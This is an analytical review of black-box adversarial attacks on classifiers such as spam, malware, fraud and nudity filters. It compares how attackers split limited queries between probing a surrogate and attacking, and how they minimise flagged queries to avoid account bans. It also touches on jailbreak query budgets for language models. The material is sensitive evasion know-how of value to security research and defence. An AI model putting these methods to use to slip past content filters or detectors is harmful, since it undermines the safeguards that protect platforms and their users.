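In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) studied how an attacker's success depends on the amount of probing. Their attacker is less selective, with no particular message to disguise, and wants many varied inputs that the classifier accepts. The attacker knows how many features there are and what values they can take, but sees only whether the classifier accepts or rejects each input.

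The attack has three phases. In the seed phase, the attacker finds an accepted input and, for one of the two strategies, a rejected one. A spammer, for example, could take a legitimate email from their own inbox. In the explore phase, the attacker starts from these seeds, sends a fixed number of probes, and collects inputs labelled with the classifier's answers. In the exploit phase, the attacker generates attacks from this collection without further feedback, which makes the scheme an explore-then-commit plan.

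Sethi and Kantardzic set the exploration budget at the number of probes the attacker can make before the defender notices and intervenes. The budget depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to wait, because probes spread out over time are less conspicuous. It does not depend on how many attacks the attacker plans to make afterwards.

The two strategies differ in what the attacker learns. With anchor points, the attacker collects accepted inputs and keeps the attacks close to or between them, without learning where the boundary is. With reverse engineering, the attacker probes near the boundary and trains a surrogate on the system's responses. They can then check any number of candidates on the surrogate without probing the system again, and can move much further from the inputs they have already tried.

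### What 1,000 probes achieved

Sethi and Kantardzic ran their experiments on ten datasets with between 8 and 61 features, repeating each experiment 30 times. Three datasets came from security: spam, network intrusions, and mouse movements that help tell people from bots. The other seven, which included credit records and sonar readings, are common tests for classifiers. The attacker made 1,000 probes and then 2,000 attacks, and always used a linear surrogate. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over the ten datasets.

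| Defender's model | Anchor points | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.7% | 91.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.0% | 92.9% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Random forest | 89.5% | 72.6% |
| Decision tree | 82.8% | 62.2% |

The averages combine some very different success rates. On the spam data, the two strategies succeeded only 8% and 11% of the time against a decision tree, but 99% and 98% of the time against a random forest of 50 trees. Sethi and Kantardzic explained that the single tree relied on a few key features, which random exploration tended to miss.

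They also uploaded the three security datasets to Google's Cloud Prediction service, which trained models of an undisclosed type. Both strategies succeeded at least 97% of the time, using 1,000 probes that cost about 50 cents. The attacks therefore worked on a remote model that the attacker knew almost nothing about. However, these models were not protecting a live service, so the test does not show how a security team would respond to the probes.

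Attacks often succeeded even when the surrogate was poor. The surrogate trained on the Google spam model classified only 48% of the original emails correctly, yet every attack based on it succeeded. Sethi and Kantardzic reasoned that the attacker needs to understand only part of the region the classifier accepts. But attacks based on a poor surrogate would also succeed against a classifier that accepts almost everything.

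### How well would blind attacks have done?

Sethi and Kantardzic did not report p(0), the success rate without probing, but their seed phase gives a rough idea of it. On the diabetes records, the attacker needed about three random inputs to find one that the linear classifier accepted and one that it rejected. That is the expected number if the classifier accepts about half of all possible inputs.

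On the cancer, sonar and chemical data, the same search took 24 to 50 tries on average, so one of the two answers must have been rare. It was probably rejection, because the classifiers accepted 98% or 99% of the anchor-point probes that followed. If so, random inputs would have succeeded more than 90% of the time. An attacker who uses 1,000 of 3,000 interactions for probing can succeed at most 2,000 times, so sending only random inputs is better if more than two thirds of them succeed. On these three datasets, an attacker whose probes and attacks counted toward the same limit should probably not have probed at all.

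On the spam data, by contrast, probing clearly helped. The seed search took about 21 tries, and the classifier accepted only half of the later probes, so it probably accepted only around 5% of random inputs. After 1,000 probes, the success rate was 93% with anchor points and 71% with reverse engineering.

In all these figures, success means only that the classifier accepted a set of feature values. The method does not ensure that anyone could write an email with those values, or that such an email would sell anything.

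### Why an attacker might want variety

Anchor points had a higher average success rate than reverse engineering against every type of model, but produced attacks that were more alike. Sethi and Kantardzic measured diversity by how far the successful attacks spread around their average, how far each lay from its five nearest neighbours, and how long the links were in the shortest network joining them all. Reverse engineering scored higher on all three.

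To see whether this mattered, they simulated a defender who records the first 2,000 attacks and blocks anything similar. The attacker, unaware of the change, then sends 2,000 more. The blacklist stopped 45% of the anchor-point attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On eight of the ten datasets, it stopped none of the reverse-engineered attacks.

At the average success rates against linear models, an anchor-point attack would succeed about 1,950 times in the first wave and 1,070 times in the second. Reverse engineering would succeed about 1,820 times in each wave, or slightly fewer where the blacklist works. The anchor-point attacker is ahead until the defender reacts, but has fewer total successes by the end of the second wave.

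Anchor points also suit attackers who can make only a few probes, because they need just one accepted input to start, whereas a surrogate needs examples from both sides of the boundary. Sethi and Kantardzic recommended anchor points for quick attacks on a newly found weakness, and reverse engineering for patient attackers who can make more probes. If an attacker moves further from the anchor points to get more variety, the success rate soon falls.

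### The knee in the curve

Sethi and Kantardzic varied the number of probes used for reverse engineering on the three datasets where that attack had done worst against a linear model: credit records, spam, and data on automated theorem proving. Success rose to around 85% at about 1,500 probes and then hardly changed. Diversity levelled off as well. In *'Security Theater'*, a shorter account of the same research, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) attributed the plateau to the surrogate having reached a "critical mass" of examples.

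This resembles the concave p(r) of the basic model, with a ceiling of about 85%. Sethi and Kantardzic advised attackers to make enough probes to reach the knee of the curve, which is good advice when probes and attacks have separate budgets.

If every probe uses up an attempt, the attacker should stop probing earlier, before the plateau, unless the curve reaches it at a sharp corner. On the plateau, another probe gains nothing and loses an attempt with an 85% chance of success. Just before the plateau, the curve is still rising, but p′(r)/p(r) has already fallen below 1/(B − r), so another probe still loses more than it gains.

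With 3,000 interactions in total on the spam data, stopping after 1,000 probes gives 2,000 × 0.71 = 1,420 successes, while continuing to the knee at 1,500 probes gives 1,500 × 0.85 = 1,275. Continuing yields more successes only if the total exceeds about 4,000 interactions. For the credit records, where the success rate was already 80% after 1,000 probes, the threshold is about 9,500. These figures are approximate, since the success rate on the spam data varied by some 20 percentage points between runs.

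Sethi and Kantardzic's results hardly test this trade-off, because no probe in their study reduced the number of attacks the attacker could make. They stated that attacks should greatly outnumber probes to justify the effort, and they generated 2,000 attacks after 1,000 probes. The measured success rates can still go into S(r), because the rate after r probes does not depend on how many attacks follow. A more serious limitation is that they state rates only for 1,000 probes or more. An attacker with a few hundred interactions in total would need to know what the first 10, 50 or 100 probes achieve.

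### Later measurements

Since 2017, researchers have greatly reduced the number of probes an attack needs. According to *SurFree* (2020), early attacks on image classifiers that returned only a decision took around a million queries per image, and later ones took a few thousand. Success at different query budgets is now a standard measure, and *BlackboxBench* (2023) applies it to a wide range of attacks. Better surrogates also need less data. The method in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* (2024) needed only a quarter of a one-million-query budget to perform about as well as a leading earlier method. Where the knee falls therefore depends on the attacker's technique as well as on the target.

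Some attacks now often succeed on the first query. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attacker with 20 ready-made surrogates fooled an image classifier on the first query 54% of the time and within 50 queries 96% of the time, generally using about three queries per image. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified should keep querying, but one who has plenty of images and wants as many successes as possible would do better to try each image once, which yields 0.54 successes per query instead of roughly a third.

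For malware, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the maximum number of queries and the evasion rate. Attackers needed more queries against detectors that changed than against static ones. Monitoring queries can further limit how much attackers gain from probing. In *MalProtect* (2023), a stateful detector held the evasion rate to a peak of about 18%, compared with an average above 70% for models without one.

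A curve of success against the number of probes also doesn't show how many probes the target rejects. While exploring with anchor points, Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker received about 500 rejections on the spam data but only about ten on the cancer data. A defender who bans users after 50 rejections would have ended the spam exploration early but would not have caught the cancer one. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) proposes counting flagged queries for this reason, but leaves open how many an attacker would need to train a surrogate.

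In the most recent results, most of the learning happens away from the target. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained an attacker on a surrogate to decide how to modify Android malware and when to submit it. With a limit of 20 queries, it evaded seven detectors 78.8% of the time on average, using a mean of 3.6 to 7.4 queries. The attacker reuses what it has learned on new malware and new detectors, so it does not have to restart the search for each input. Transferring the learned method to a new target was 82% more successful than transferring finished samples that had fooled the surrogate. Defenders can use the same attacker to train their models, which reduced its success rate to below 17% even when it had full access to the detector. The protection weakened when attackers gained new ways to modify their malware.

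Some attackers can't get suitable data for offline training. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, argued that card fraudsters seldom have access to labelled transactions. They also have a limited number of stolen cards, which the bank may block, and each transaction is both a probe and an attack. Lunghi and colleagues therefore designed an attacker to maximise the total number of successful frauds from the first transaction onwards.

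An attacker gives up far fewer successes to exploration under this count than under S(r). If accepted probes had counted as successes on Sethi and Kantardzic's spam data, the anchor-point attacker would have collected about 500 while exploring and 1,860 afterwards, a total of 2,360 from 3,000 interactions. If a bank blocked the card after every rejection, a fraudster would have used up about 500 cards in the same exploration phase.

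## A spam filter and 1,000 queries: when to switch from learning to attacking

Sethi and Kantardzic gave their attacker separate allowances for probes and attacks. In *AMEBA*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Lucchese (2021) counted both toward a single limit. Their attacker could send 1,000 queries to a classifier, such as a spam filter, and wanted to cause as many misclassifications as possible. The paper compared 15 fixed ways of dividing the queries between learning and attacking with a method that chose which to do after each answer.

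### The two-step surrogate attack

The attacker usually starts by sending the target ordinary inputs and training a surrogate on its answers. They then look offline for small changes to an input that make the surrogate misclassify it, and send the changed input to the target in the hope that the target makes the same mistake. Each training input and each attack uses one query, so an attacker who trains on 400 inputs can send at most 600 attacks.

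This is the trade-off in the S(r) model. The training queries are the probes, and p(r) is the transfer rate of a surrogate trained on r answers. The match is exact only if the attacker always has another input ready that fools the surrogate.

Earlier research often left some queries out of the count. Cazzaro's master's thesis on the same method, *AMEBA* (2021), describes the experiments in which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the two-step attack. They used about 2,000 queries to train surrogates of digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, and reached misclassification rates of 96% and 91%. They made the attacks from 10,000 test images but did not count the queries needed to submit these. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) had also noted that earlier researchers had not explicitly tried to minimise the total number of interactions with the target.

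Even when every query is counted, a surrogate can reduce the total, because the attacker can reuse it for every input. Cazzaro cites one attack that used no surrogate and needed 200 queries on average for each handwritten digit, so a budget of 1,000 would cover about five digits.

### Choosing between training and attacking

Each round of AMEBA ("Adversarial Multi-armEd BAndit") uses exactly one query, either to Train or to Attack. In a Train round, the attacker asks the target to classify an unlabelled input, adds the answer to the training data and retrains the surrogate. In an Attack round, the attacker takes a candidate from a queue and looks for a change that fools the surrogate. If they find one, they send the changed input to the target. Otherwise they move the candidate to the back of the queue and try the next one. If no candidate in the queue can fool the surrogate, they train instead.

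Both actions earn a reward of 1 or 0. An attack earns 1 if the target misclassifies the changed input. A training query earns 1 if it makes the surrogate better at predicting the target's answers. The attacker checks this without further queries, using ten-fold cross-validation. They split the labelled data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If the average accuracy is higher than it was before they added the new answer, the query earns 1.

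The attacker then picks actions by Thompson sampling, a standard method for multi-armed bandits. For each action, they count successes, S, and failures, F, with both counts starting at 1. These counts define a Beta distribution, which is the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet tally in the airport model. In each round, the attacker draws one random number from each action's distribution, takes the action with the higher number, and updates that action's counts.

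Suppose six of eight attacks and two of eight training queries have succeeded. The distributions are Beta(7, 3), with a mean of 0.7, and Beta(3, 7), with a mean of 0.3. The attacker will choose Attack about 97% of the time and Train about 3%. The occasional training query guards against giving up on an action because of a few unlucky results. As the counts grow, the distributions narrow and the attacker chooses the action that looks worse less often.

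### A bandit whose odds change

Thompson sampling is designed for problems in which each action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. AMEBA breaks this assumption because each training query changes the surrogate. A better surrogate raises the success rate of later attacks and leaves less for later training to improve. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that training and attacking help each other. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the case for the method rests on experiments rather than on the theorems about bandits.

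AMEBA's rewards also don't account for the number of attacks remaining. In the S(r) model, a training query is worth (B − r) · p′(r), where B − r is that number. A query that raises the transfer rate by 0.2 percentage points brings one extra success when 500 attacks remain and a hundredth of a success when five remain, but AMEBA gives it a reward of 1 in both cases. The scheme also gives a small gain in accuracy the same reward as a successful attack, although only successful attacks count towards the attacker's goal.

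An attacker who knew how the transfer rate grows with training would have no reason to alternate between training and attacking. In any plan where a training query comes directly after an attack, swapping the two keeps the number of each the same and gives the attack a better surrogate. Repeating the swap moves all the training to the front, which is the ordinary two-step plan. This argument assumes that more training never lowers the transfer rate, that suitable inputs never run out, and that the surrogate learns nothing from attacks. The last assumption holds by design in AMEBA, which uses the target's verdict on each changed input only to update its counts and does not add it to the training data.

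An adaptive method can still help an attacker who does not know how much training is enough. In the spam-data runs that Calzavara and colleagues plotted, the order of training and attacking depended on the target. Against two ensembles of decision trees, when the attacker could make only small changes, AMEBA trained first, then mostly attacked, and trained again at the end when the remaining candidates could no longer fool the surrogate. Against a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, it attacked first, ran into difficulty, trained for a while, then attacked again. When the attacker could make larger changes, attacks dominated for most of the run.

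### AMEBA against 15 fixed plans

Calzavara and colleagues used three public datasets: Spambase (4,601 emails), Wine Quality (6,495 wines to sort into red and white) and CodRNA (488,565 RNA sequences). For each dataset, they trained a random forest, an AdaBoost ensemble of decision trees and a logistic regression as targets. The targets were between 93% and 99% accurate. The surrogate was always a linear classifier.

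The attacker had 1,000 queries (T = 1,000) and used the first 100 to collect a starting set of training data, which left 900 rounds for AMEBA. Under the fixed plans, the attacker trained on 100, 150, 200 and so on up to 800 inputs, and used the remaining queries for attacks. All results are averages over ten runs. The table gives the number of successful attacks on the random forests. The smaller and larger changes refer to how far the attacker could move an input from its original feature values.

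| Dataset | Allowed change | AMEBA | Best fixed plan | AMEBA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | smaller | 395 | 245 | 61% |
| Spambase | larger | 560 | 462 | 21% |
| Wine | smaller | 241 | 230 | 5% |
| Wine | larger | 454 | 406 | 12% |
| CodRNA | smaller | 411 | 290 | 42% |
| CodRNA | larger | 560 | 475 | 18% |

AMEBA beat the best fixed plan by 5% to 75% on all three datasets and against all three types of target. Its lead was largest against the logistic regression on Spambase, where it had 326 successes and the best fixed plan had 186.

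The comparison favors the fixed plans because the best of the 15 was picked in hindsight, and an attacker with only 1,000 queries cannot try them all to find it. Successes rose and then fell as the training share grew, and the share at which they peaked varied between targets. Even the 11 extra successes on Wine are therefore useful, because AMEBA achieved them without being given the best share in advance.

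Calzavara and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 queries, allowing only the smaller changes, and AMEBA again had more successes than the best fixed plan for every dataset and target. On Spambase with a random forest, it had 902 successes to the best fixed plan's 644, a lead of 40%, down from 61% with 1,000 queries. The best fixed plans usually used a fairly small share of the 2,000 queries for training, even though more training would have improved the transfer rate. This fits the basic model, in which the attacker should stop learning well before the success rate reaches its maximum.

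Any misclassification counted as a success here, including a legitimate email that the filter marked as spam. About three fifths of the Spambase emails are legitimate, so the number of successes is not the number of spam messages that got through. As in Sethi and Kantardzic's experiments, the attacks were sets of feature values, not finished emails.

### Unspent queries

The best fixed plan's 245 successes on Spambase look low for a budget of 1,000 queries. Its transfer rates against the random forest were between 89% and 94%, so 245 successes imply only about 260 to 275 attacks. If the plan had used its whole budget, it would have trained on at least 725 emails, but the nearest sizes Calzavara and colleagues tested were 700 and 750. Training on 700 leaves 300 queries for attacks, at least 25 more than the estimate. Training on 750 leaves 250, and 245 successes would then need a transfer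 rate of 98%, above the reported range.

The best fixed plan therefore left between 25 and about 640 queries unused, depending on which training size was best. With the larger changes, the arithmetic is less conclusive, because a plan that trained on 500 emails and sent 500 attacks could have had 462 successes, a transfer rate of 92%, and used every query.

This happened because the experiment gave a fixed plan that trained on n emails only 1,000 − n candidates to attack with, one for each remaining query. If a candidate could not fool the surrogate, the attacker discarded it and its query went unused, whereas under AMEBA the query was always used for something else.

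AMEBA's extra successes came from sending more attacks, since its attacks were no more likely to transfer. Against the random forest on CodRNA, its transfer rate was 64% and the best fixed plan's was 65%. Judging by the success counts, AMEBA sent about 640 attacks and the fixed plan about 450. Against the logistic regression on Spambase, AMEBA's transfer rate was 66% with an estimated 490 attacks, and the fixed plan's was 70% with an estimated 270.

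AMEBA also had more inputs. It drew its training emails from a separate pool of about 2,000, which left all 900 candidates to attack, while the fixed plans took their extra training emails out of the 900. How much this matters depends on the training size of the best fixed plan. If that plan trained on 100 emails, it had the same 900 candidates as AMEBA. If it trained on 400, it had 600 candidates, and giving it all 900 would raise its expected total from 245 to about 370. If it trained on 450, having all 900 would raise the total to about 400, slightly more than AMEBA's 395. In both of these cases, the plan had enough unused queries for the extra attacks.

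### Second chances for failed candidates

AMEBA's other advantage is that it can retry a candidate that failed. Once the surrogate has changed, an email that could not evade the old version may evade the new one. To test how much these retries matter, Calzavara and colleagues ran AMEBA on Spambase and made it discard failed candidates. They plotted the results, and Cazzaro gives the numbers for two of the three targets.

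| Target | Allowed change | AMEBA | AMEBA without retries | Best fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | smaller | 395 | 192 | 245 |
| Random forest | larger | 560 | 356 | 462 |
| Logistic regression | smaller | 326 | 210 | 186 |
| Logistic regression | larger | 437 | 377 | 351 |

(For the random forest with larger changes, Cazzaro puts the best fixed plan at 427 rather than 462. AMEBA without retries is behind either way.)

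Without retries, AMEBA lost its advantage against the random forest and fell well behind. Against the logistic regression, it kept part of its lead. With the smaller changes, AMEBA was ahead by 140 successes with retries and by 24 without them, so about five sixths of the gain depended on retries.

The test may overstate the importance of retries, because it puts an attacker who starts early at a disadvantage. When AMEBA attacks with a poor surrogate, it may have to go through many candidates before it finds one worth sending. Without retries, it can't return to those candidates once the surrogate improves. A fixed plan also evaluates each candidate only once, but after all the training.

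The results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, support the same conclusion as the spam results. The attacker had 3,000 queries to use against neural networks. Against one network, according to Cazzaro, AMEBA had 2,176 successes at a transfer rate of 77%, while the best fixed plan had 1,337. AMEBA must have sent about 2,830 attacks, which leaves fewer than 100 of its 2,900 rounds for training. Most of the 62% gap probably comes from AMEBA retraining its surrogate a few dozen times and retrying failed candidates. The timing of the switch and the supply of candidates can't explain the gap, because one of the fixed plans also trained on only 100 images and had all 2,900 candidates to attack with.

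In their conference slides, Calzavara and colleagues called the retry queue "fundamental". Retrying an email is useful only after the surrogate has changed, since an unchanged surrogate gives the same result. But the attacker doesn't have to choose between training and attacking at every query. An attacker could train once, try all the candidates, spend some of the remaining queries on more training, and then retry the candidates that failed. Calzavara and colleagues did not test this simpler plan, so their experiments do not separate the value of choosing each action by Thompson sampling from the value of a second pass.

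The benefit also depends on a shortage of inputs. Someone with one thousand stolen cards or a few hundred malware samples may well run out of candidates before running out of queries. A spammer who can write unlimited messages can replace each failed candidate and use every query, so the fixed plan's higher transfer rate becomes an advantage. If the best fixed plan on Spambase trained on 550 emails or fewer, using all its remaining queries at a transfer rate of 89% would have produced at least 400 successes.

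### How long to learn before committing

General results about AMEBA are hard to prove because its two actions affect each other. Mathematicians know much more about a simpler problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly between two options with fixed average rewards. An attacker faces this problem when choosing between two ways to disguise a message without knowing which works better. Every trial is also an attempt, and the loss from learning is the number of attempts that use the worse disguise.

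Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out how much payoff the chooser loses by learning in a separate phase in this setting. Payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the averages differ by Δ, and there are T rounds. Regret is the expected payoff the chooser loses by not picking the better option every time.

If the chooser knows the gap but not which option is better, the simplest plan is to try each option n times and then stay with whichever did better. A longer test wastes more rounds on the worse option, while a shorter one carries a greater risk of committing to it for all the remaining rounds. The best n is approximately

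n = (2/Δ²) · W( T²Δ⁴ / 32π )

where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(y) · e^W(y) = y. It grows about as slowly as a logarithm.

Suppose the two disguises work 45% and 55% of the time. The outcome of one attempt has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the gap of 10 percentage points corresponds to Δ = 0.2. With 1,000 messages, the attacker should try each disguise about 103 times, which uses 21% of the messages in total. With 10,000 messages, they should try each about 283 times, which uses 6%.

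A chooser who can look at the results along the way does better by not fixing n in advance. They alternate between the options and stop when the difference between the observed averages reaches

ln(TΔ²) / (nΔ)

where n is now the number of trials of each option so far. Early on, only a very large difference is enough to stop. In the example with 10,000 messages, this rule stops after about 150 trials of each disguise on average, roughly half of the fixed number, because a clear early lead ends the test. The plan is still explore-then-commit, with optimal stopping in place of a fixed length.

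When the gap is unknown, no single n works well. At T = 10,000, a gap of 20 percentage points calls for about 100 trials of each option, while a gap of 10 points calls for 283. Garivier and colleagues called fixed lengths "hopeless" in this case. Their alternative is to keep testing until the difference between the averages exceeds

√( 4 · ln(T/2n) / n )

which takes longer when the options are close together. Feit and Berman's formula for marketing tests does give a fixed length, but only because it assumes that the firm knows from past campaigns how large such gaps tend to be. An attacker who has worked against many similar filters might have that knowledge too.

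### What a fixed switch loses

A plan that commits for good can't switch if the chosen option starts to perform badly, so the chooser needs to be very sure before committing. A fully sequential plan needs less certainty because it usually picks the option that looks better but returns to the other when the evidence weakens. One well-known method, UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and always picks the option with the higher total, so an option that has had few trials gets another chance.

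Garivier and colleagues proved how regret grows with T for each kind of plan when T is very large.

| Plan | Gap known | Gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials, then commit | 4 ln(T)/Δ | no suitable length |
| Stop when the evidence is strong enough, then commit | ln(T)/Δ | 4 ln(T)/Δ |
| Keep adapting throughout | ln(T)/(2Δ) | 2 ln(T)/Δ |

Continued adaptation thus halves the regret of the best explore-then-commit plan, whether or not the gap is known. With a known gap, it cuts the regret of a fixed-length test to an eighth. The factor of two applies to plans that try the options equally often while learning. Garivier and colleagues pointed out that without this condition, one could describe a fully adaptive plan as a learning phase that never ends, so explore-then-commit plans would no longer be distinct from fully adaptive ones.

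The factor matters less than its size suggests because it applies to a small quantity. In the example with 10,000 messages, always using the better disguise would give 5,500 successes. A fixed test of 283 trials per disguise loses about 36 of these, while choosing a disguise blindly would lose 500 on average. Most of the benefit of learning therefore comes from running a comparison of sensible length, and continued adaptation can recover at most the few dozen successes that the fixed test loses.

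The formulas for very large T also overestimate the losses at realistic budgets. In the same example, 4 ln(T)/Δ gives a loss of about 92 successes, two and a half times the plan's actual loss of 36. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, found a similar discrepancy with real data such as movie ratings. Algorithms that are optimal for very large T had less regret than the theoretical limit at every horizon tested.

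The plans also rank differently over short horizons. Garivier and colleagues simulated their five strategies with a gap of Δ = 0.2. The strategy that tests until the evidence is strong enough, without knowing the gap, did very well at first. Others overtook it only once TΔ² was much larger than 10, or many more than 250 rounds at this gap.

A plan can also recover the lost factor without adapting at every step. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) studies a chooser who makes a provisional choice, then returns for another round of learning before making a final choice. It proves that two rounds are enough to match the best possible regret when T is very large. The untested second pass on Spambase would follow a similar idea, although the theorem does not cover it.

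These results cannot explain AMEBA's lead. In the two-option problem, trying the better option brings rewards even during the learning phase, and each option's average reward never changes. A training query in AMEBA adds no successes itself, but it changes how likely later attacks are to succeed. The leads of 5% to 75% are also differences in total successes, while the theory compares only shortfalls from the best possible total.

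### When a fixed switch is still sensible

An attacker can adapt only with feedback during the attack phase. A fraudster sees at once whether a payment went through, but a spammer may not learn whether a message reached the inbox. Without that feedback, the attacker has no basis for changing the plan and might as well decide the length of the learning phase beforehand.

A single switch can also be the better choice when the first real attack is likely to get the attacker banned or the weakness fixed, because the attacker should then finish learning first. An adaptive method like AMEBA, which may attack in the first few rounds to see how well attacks work, would expose the attacker while the surrogate is still poor. The targets in Calzavara and colleagues' experiments never reacted, so the results do not account for this risk.

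Sometimes the attacker knows how many queries it will take to learn the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks that copy a model by solving equations for its parameters. A logistic regression on Spambase's 54 features has 55 parameters. If the target returned exact scores, 55 suitable queries would in principle recover every parameter, and further training queries would be pointless. AMEBA's targets return only a category, so this method is not available.

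Finally, adaptation takes computing time because the attacker retrains the surrogate after each training query. With a linear surrogate this hardly matters, since a full AMEBA attack with 1,000 queries took at most about ten minutes. With neural networks on MNIST, it took from 16 minutes to more than five hours. An attacker with little time might prefer to train the surrogate only once. In a contest, the rules may determine when to switch by separating practice from scored attempts.

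### Attacks that need less training on the target

Later attacks have tended to use fewer training queries rather than improve how queries are split between learning and attacking. The method in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks* did better with 500,000 queries than an older method of the same kind did with one million. Its surrogate learns only how to produce successful attacks, while the older method's surrogate had to learn the whole range of the data. Both query counts are far larger than the budget of AMEBA's attacker.

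An attacker who has ready-made surrogate models may not need to train one on the target's answers. In *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022), the attack needed only a few queries for most images, largely because the attacker could already tell from the surrogates which changes would work. Using four surrogates worked better than using one.

The same trade-off appears within the search for a single input. When a classifier returns only a decision, many attacks first send a batch of small variations to estimate the most promising direction, then move in that direction. A larger batch gives a better estimate but leaves fewer queries for moving. One earlier attack made the batches larger as the search went on. *SurFree* skips this estimate and uses all its queries to try moves, an approach intended for small query budgets.

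AMEBA starts every attack with no estimate of whether training or attacking will be more useful, so it has to use part of its 1,000 queries to find out. By contrast, McFadden and colleagues' malware attacker learns beforehand, on a surrogate, when to submit a sample.

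## Content filters: when a flagged query costs more than an unflagged one

AMEBA counts every query equally against the attacker. But when someone tries to get a forbidden picture past a social network's content filter, a flagged query may lose them their account, while an accepted one does them almost no harm.

### Putting a price on flags

Let an accepted query cost 1 and a flagged query cost c. An attacker who makes A accepted and F flagged queries pays

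total cost = A + c · F

Suppose an attacker can learn the same thing from either of two plans. The short plan takes 20 queries, 10 of them flagged, while the long plan takes 60 queries, 2 of them flagged.

| Price of a flagged query (c) | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 6 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 1,010 | 258 |

Simply counting queries always favours the short plan, which is the right choice only if c is below 6.

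Research on jailbreaks (attempts to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse) still often counts flagged and unflagged queries equally. *Fair ASR* (2026) warns that repeated adversarial queries can lead to restrictions or suspension, yet proposes a budget in which every call to the target counts the same. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) lowers an attack's score for each extra query, whether or not the target flagged it. Equal counting is easier to apply because anyone can count calls, whereas a service may not reveal which ones it flagged.

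### How many queries the filter flags

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Edoardo Debenedetti, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr re-evaluated several published attacks on image classifiers, taking flagged queries into account. The attacks were decision-based, meaning that the attacker sees only the classifier's verdict. The researchers used ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the picture the label the attacker wanted to avoid. The table shows the median number of queries needed to fool the classifier with a change below a set size. Some attacks limit the overall change to the image and others limit the largest change to any pixel.

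| Attack | Limit on | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | overall change | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | overall change | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | overall change | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | overall change | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | largest pixel change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | largest pixel change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Attacks with fewer queries also had fewer flags, but even the most economical had 244 flags for a single picture.

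### Exchanging flags for accepted queries

Attackers trigger many of these flags while searching for the point between an accepted image and a flagged one where the filter's verdict changes. Binary search finds that point with the fewest queries, but about half of those queries are flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues compared the problem to a well-known puzzle, in which someone has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking only a limited number of eggs. A flag corresponds to a broken egg. With n queries and at most F flags, a searcher can distinguish

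C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, F)

possible thresholds, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 1,000 possible thresholds, the worst case is as follows.

| Flags allowed | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 1 | 999 |

Reducing the limit from ten flags to five takes only one more query. Going from two flags to one takes 954 more.

The redesigned attacks in the 2023 study show a similar pattern. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced halving with searches that allow one or two flags, and made other changes to some attacks. Their best versions reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The table gives approximate counts calculated from their reported ratios, listing flagged queries before accepted ones.

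| Attack | Original | Two flags per search | One flag per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 / 4,756 | 1,216 / 22,000 | 686 / 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump (overall change) | 953 / 799 | 1,222 / 24,000 | 611 / 1.1 million |
| RayS | 244 / 84 | 138 / 77 | 103 / 287 |

For RayS, the two-flag version is better than the original for any value of c, because it reduces both flagged and accepted queries. The one-flag version becomes the best choice once c exceeds about 6. For HopSkipJump, the one-flag version avoids 342 flags but makes more than a million extra accepted queries, so it is worthwhile only if a flag is at least as bad for the attacker as about 3,300 accepted queries.

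Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial nudity filter, using 200 pictures. The original attack took 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the redesigned attack took 311, with 79 flagged. The two cost the same when a flagged query costs about 1.9 times as much as an unflagged one (c ≈ 1.9), so the redesigned attack is better even if a flagged query costs only twice as much. The test measured the number of flags but not how a social network would react to them, because the filter's operator charged the same for every query and expected customers to submit pictures containing nudity. The changes to the pictures were also large enough to notice.

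### What a flag is worth

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated c from platforms' published rules. In October 2023, Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photos in an album. At seven flags per account, the original RayS attack would need 25 accounts for each picture and the redesigned one 12. They concluded that an account could make 1,000 to 10,000 accepted queries for each flagged one, and used this ratio as c. With c in that range, the redesigned RayS clearly saves the attacker money, but the redesigned HopSkipJump might not.

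The main experiments counted only flagged queries against the attacker. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, objected that accepted queries also use up an attacker's resources when there are enough of them. Their example was an attacker on X, which limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day, and they assumed that an account survives ten flags. The redesigned HopSkipJump makes about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flags would use up ten accounts, while the accepted queries would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account each time one reached its daily limit.

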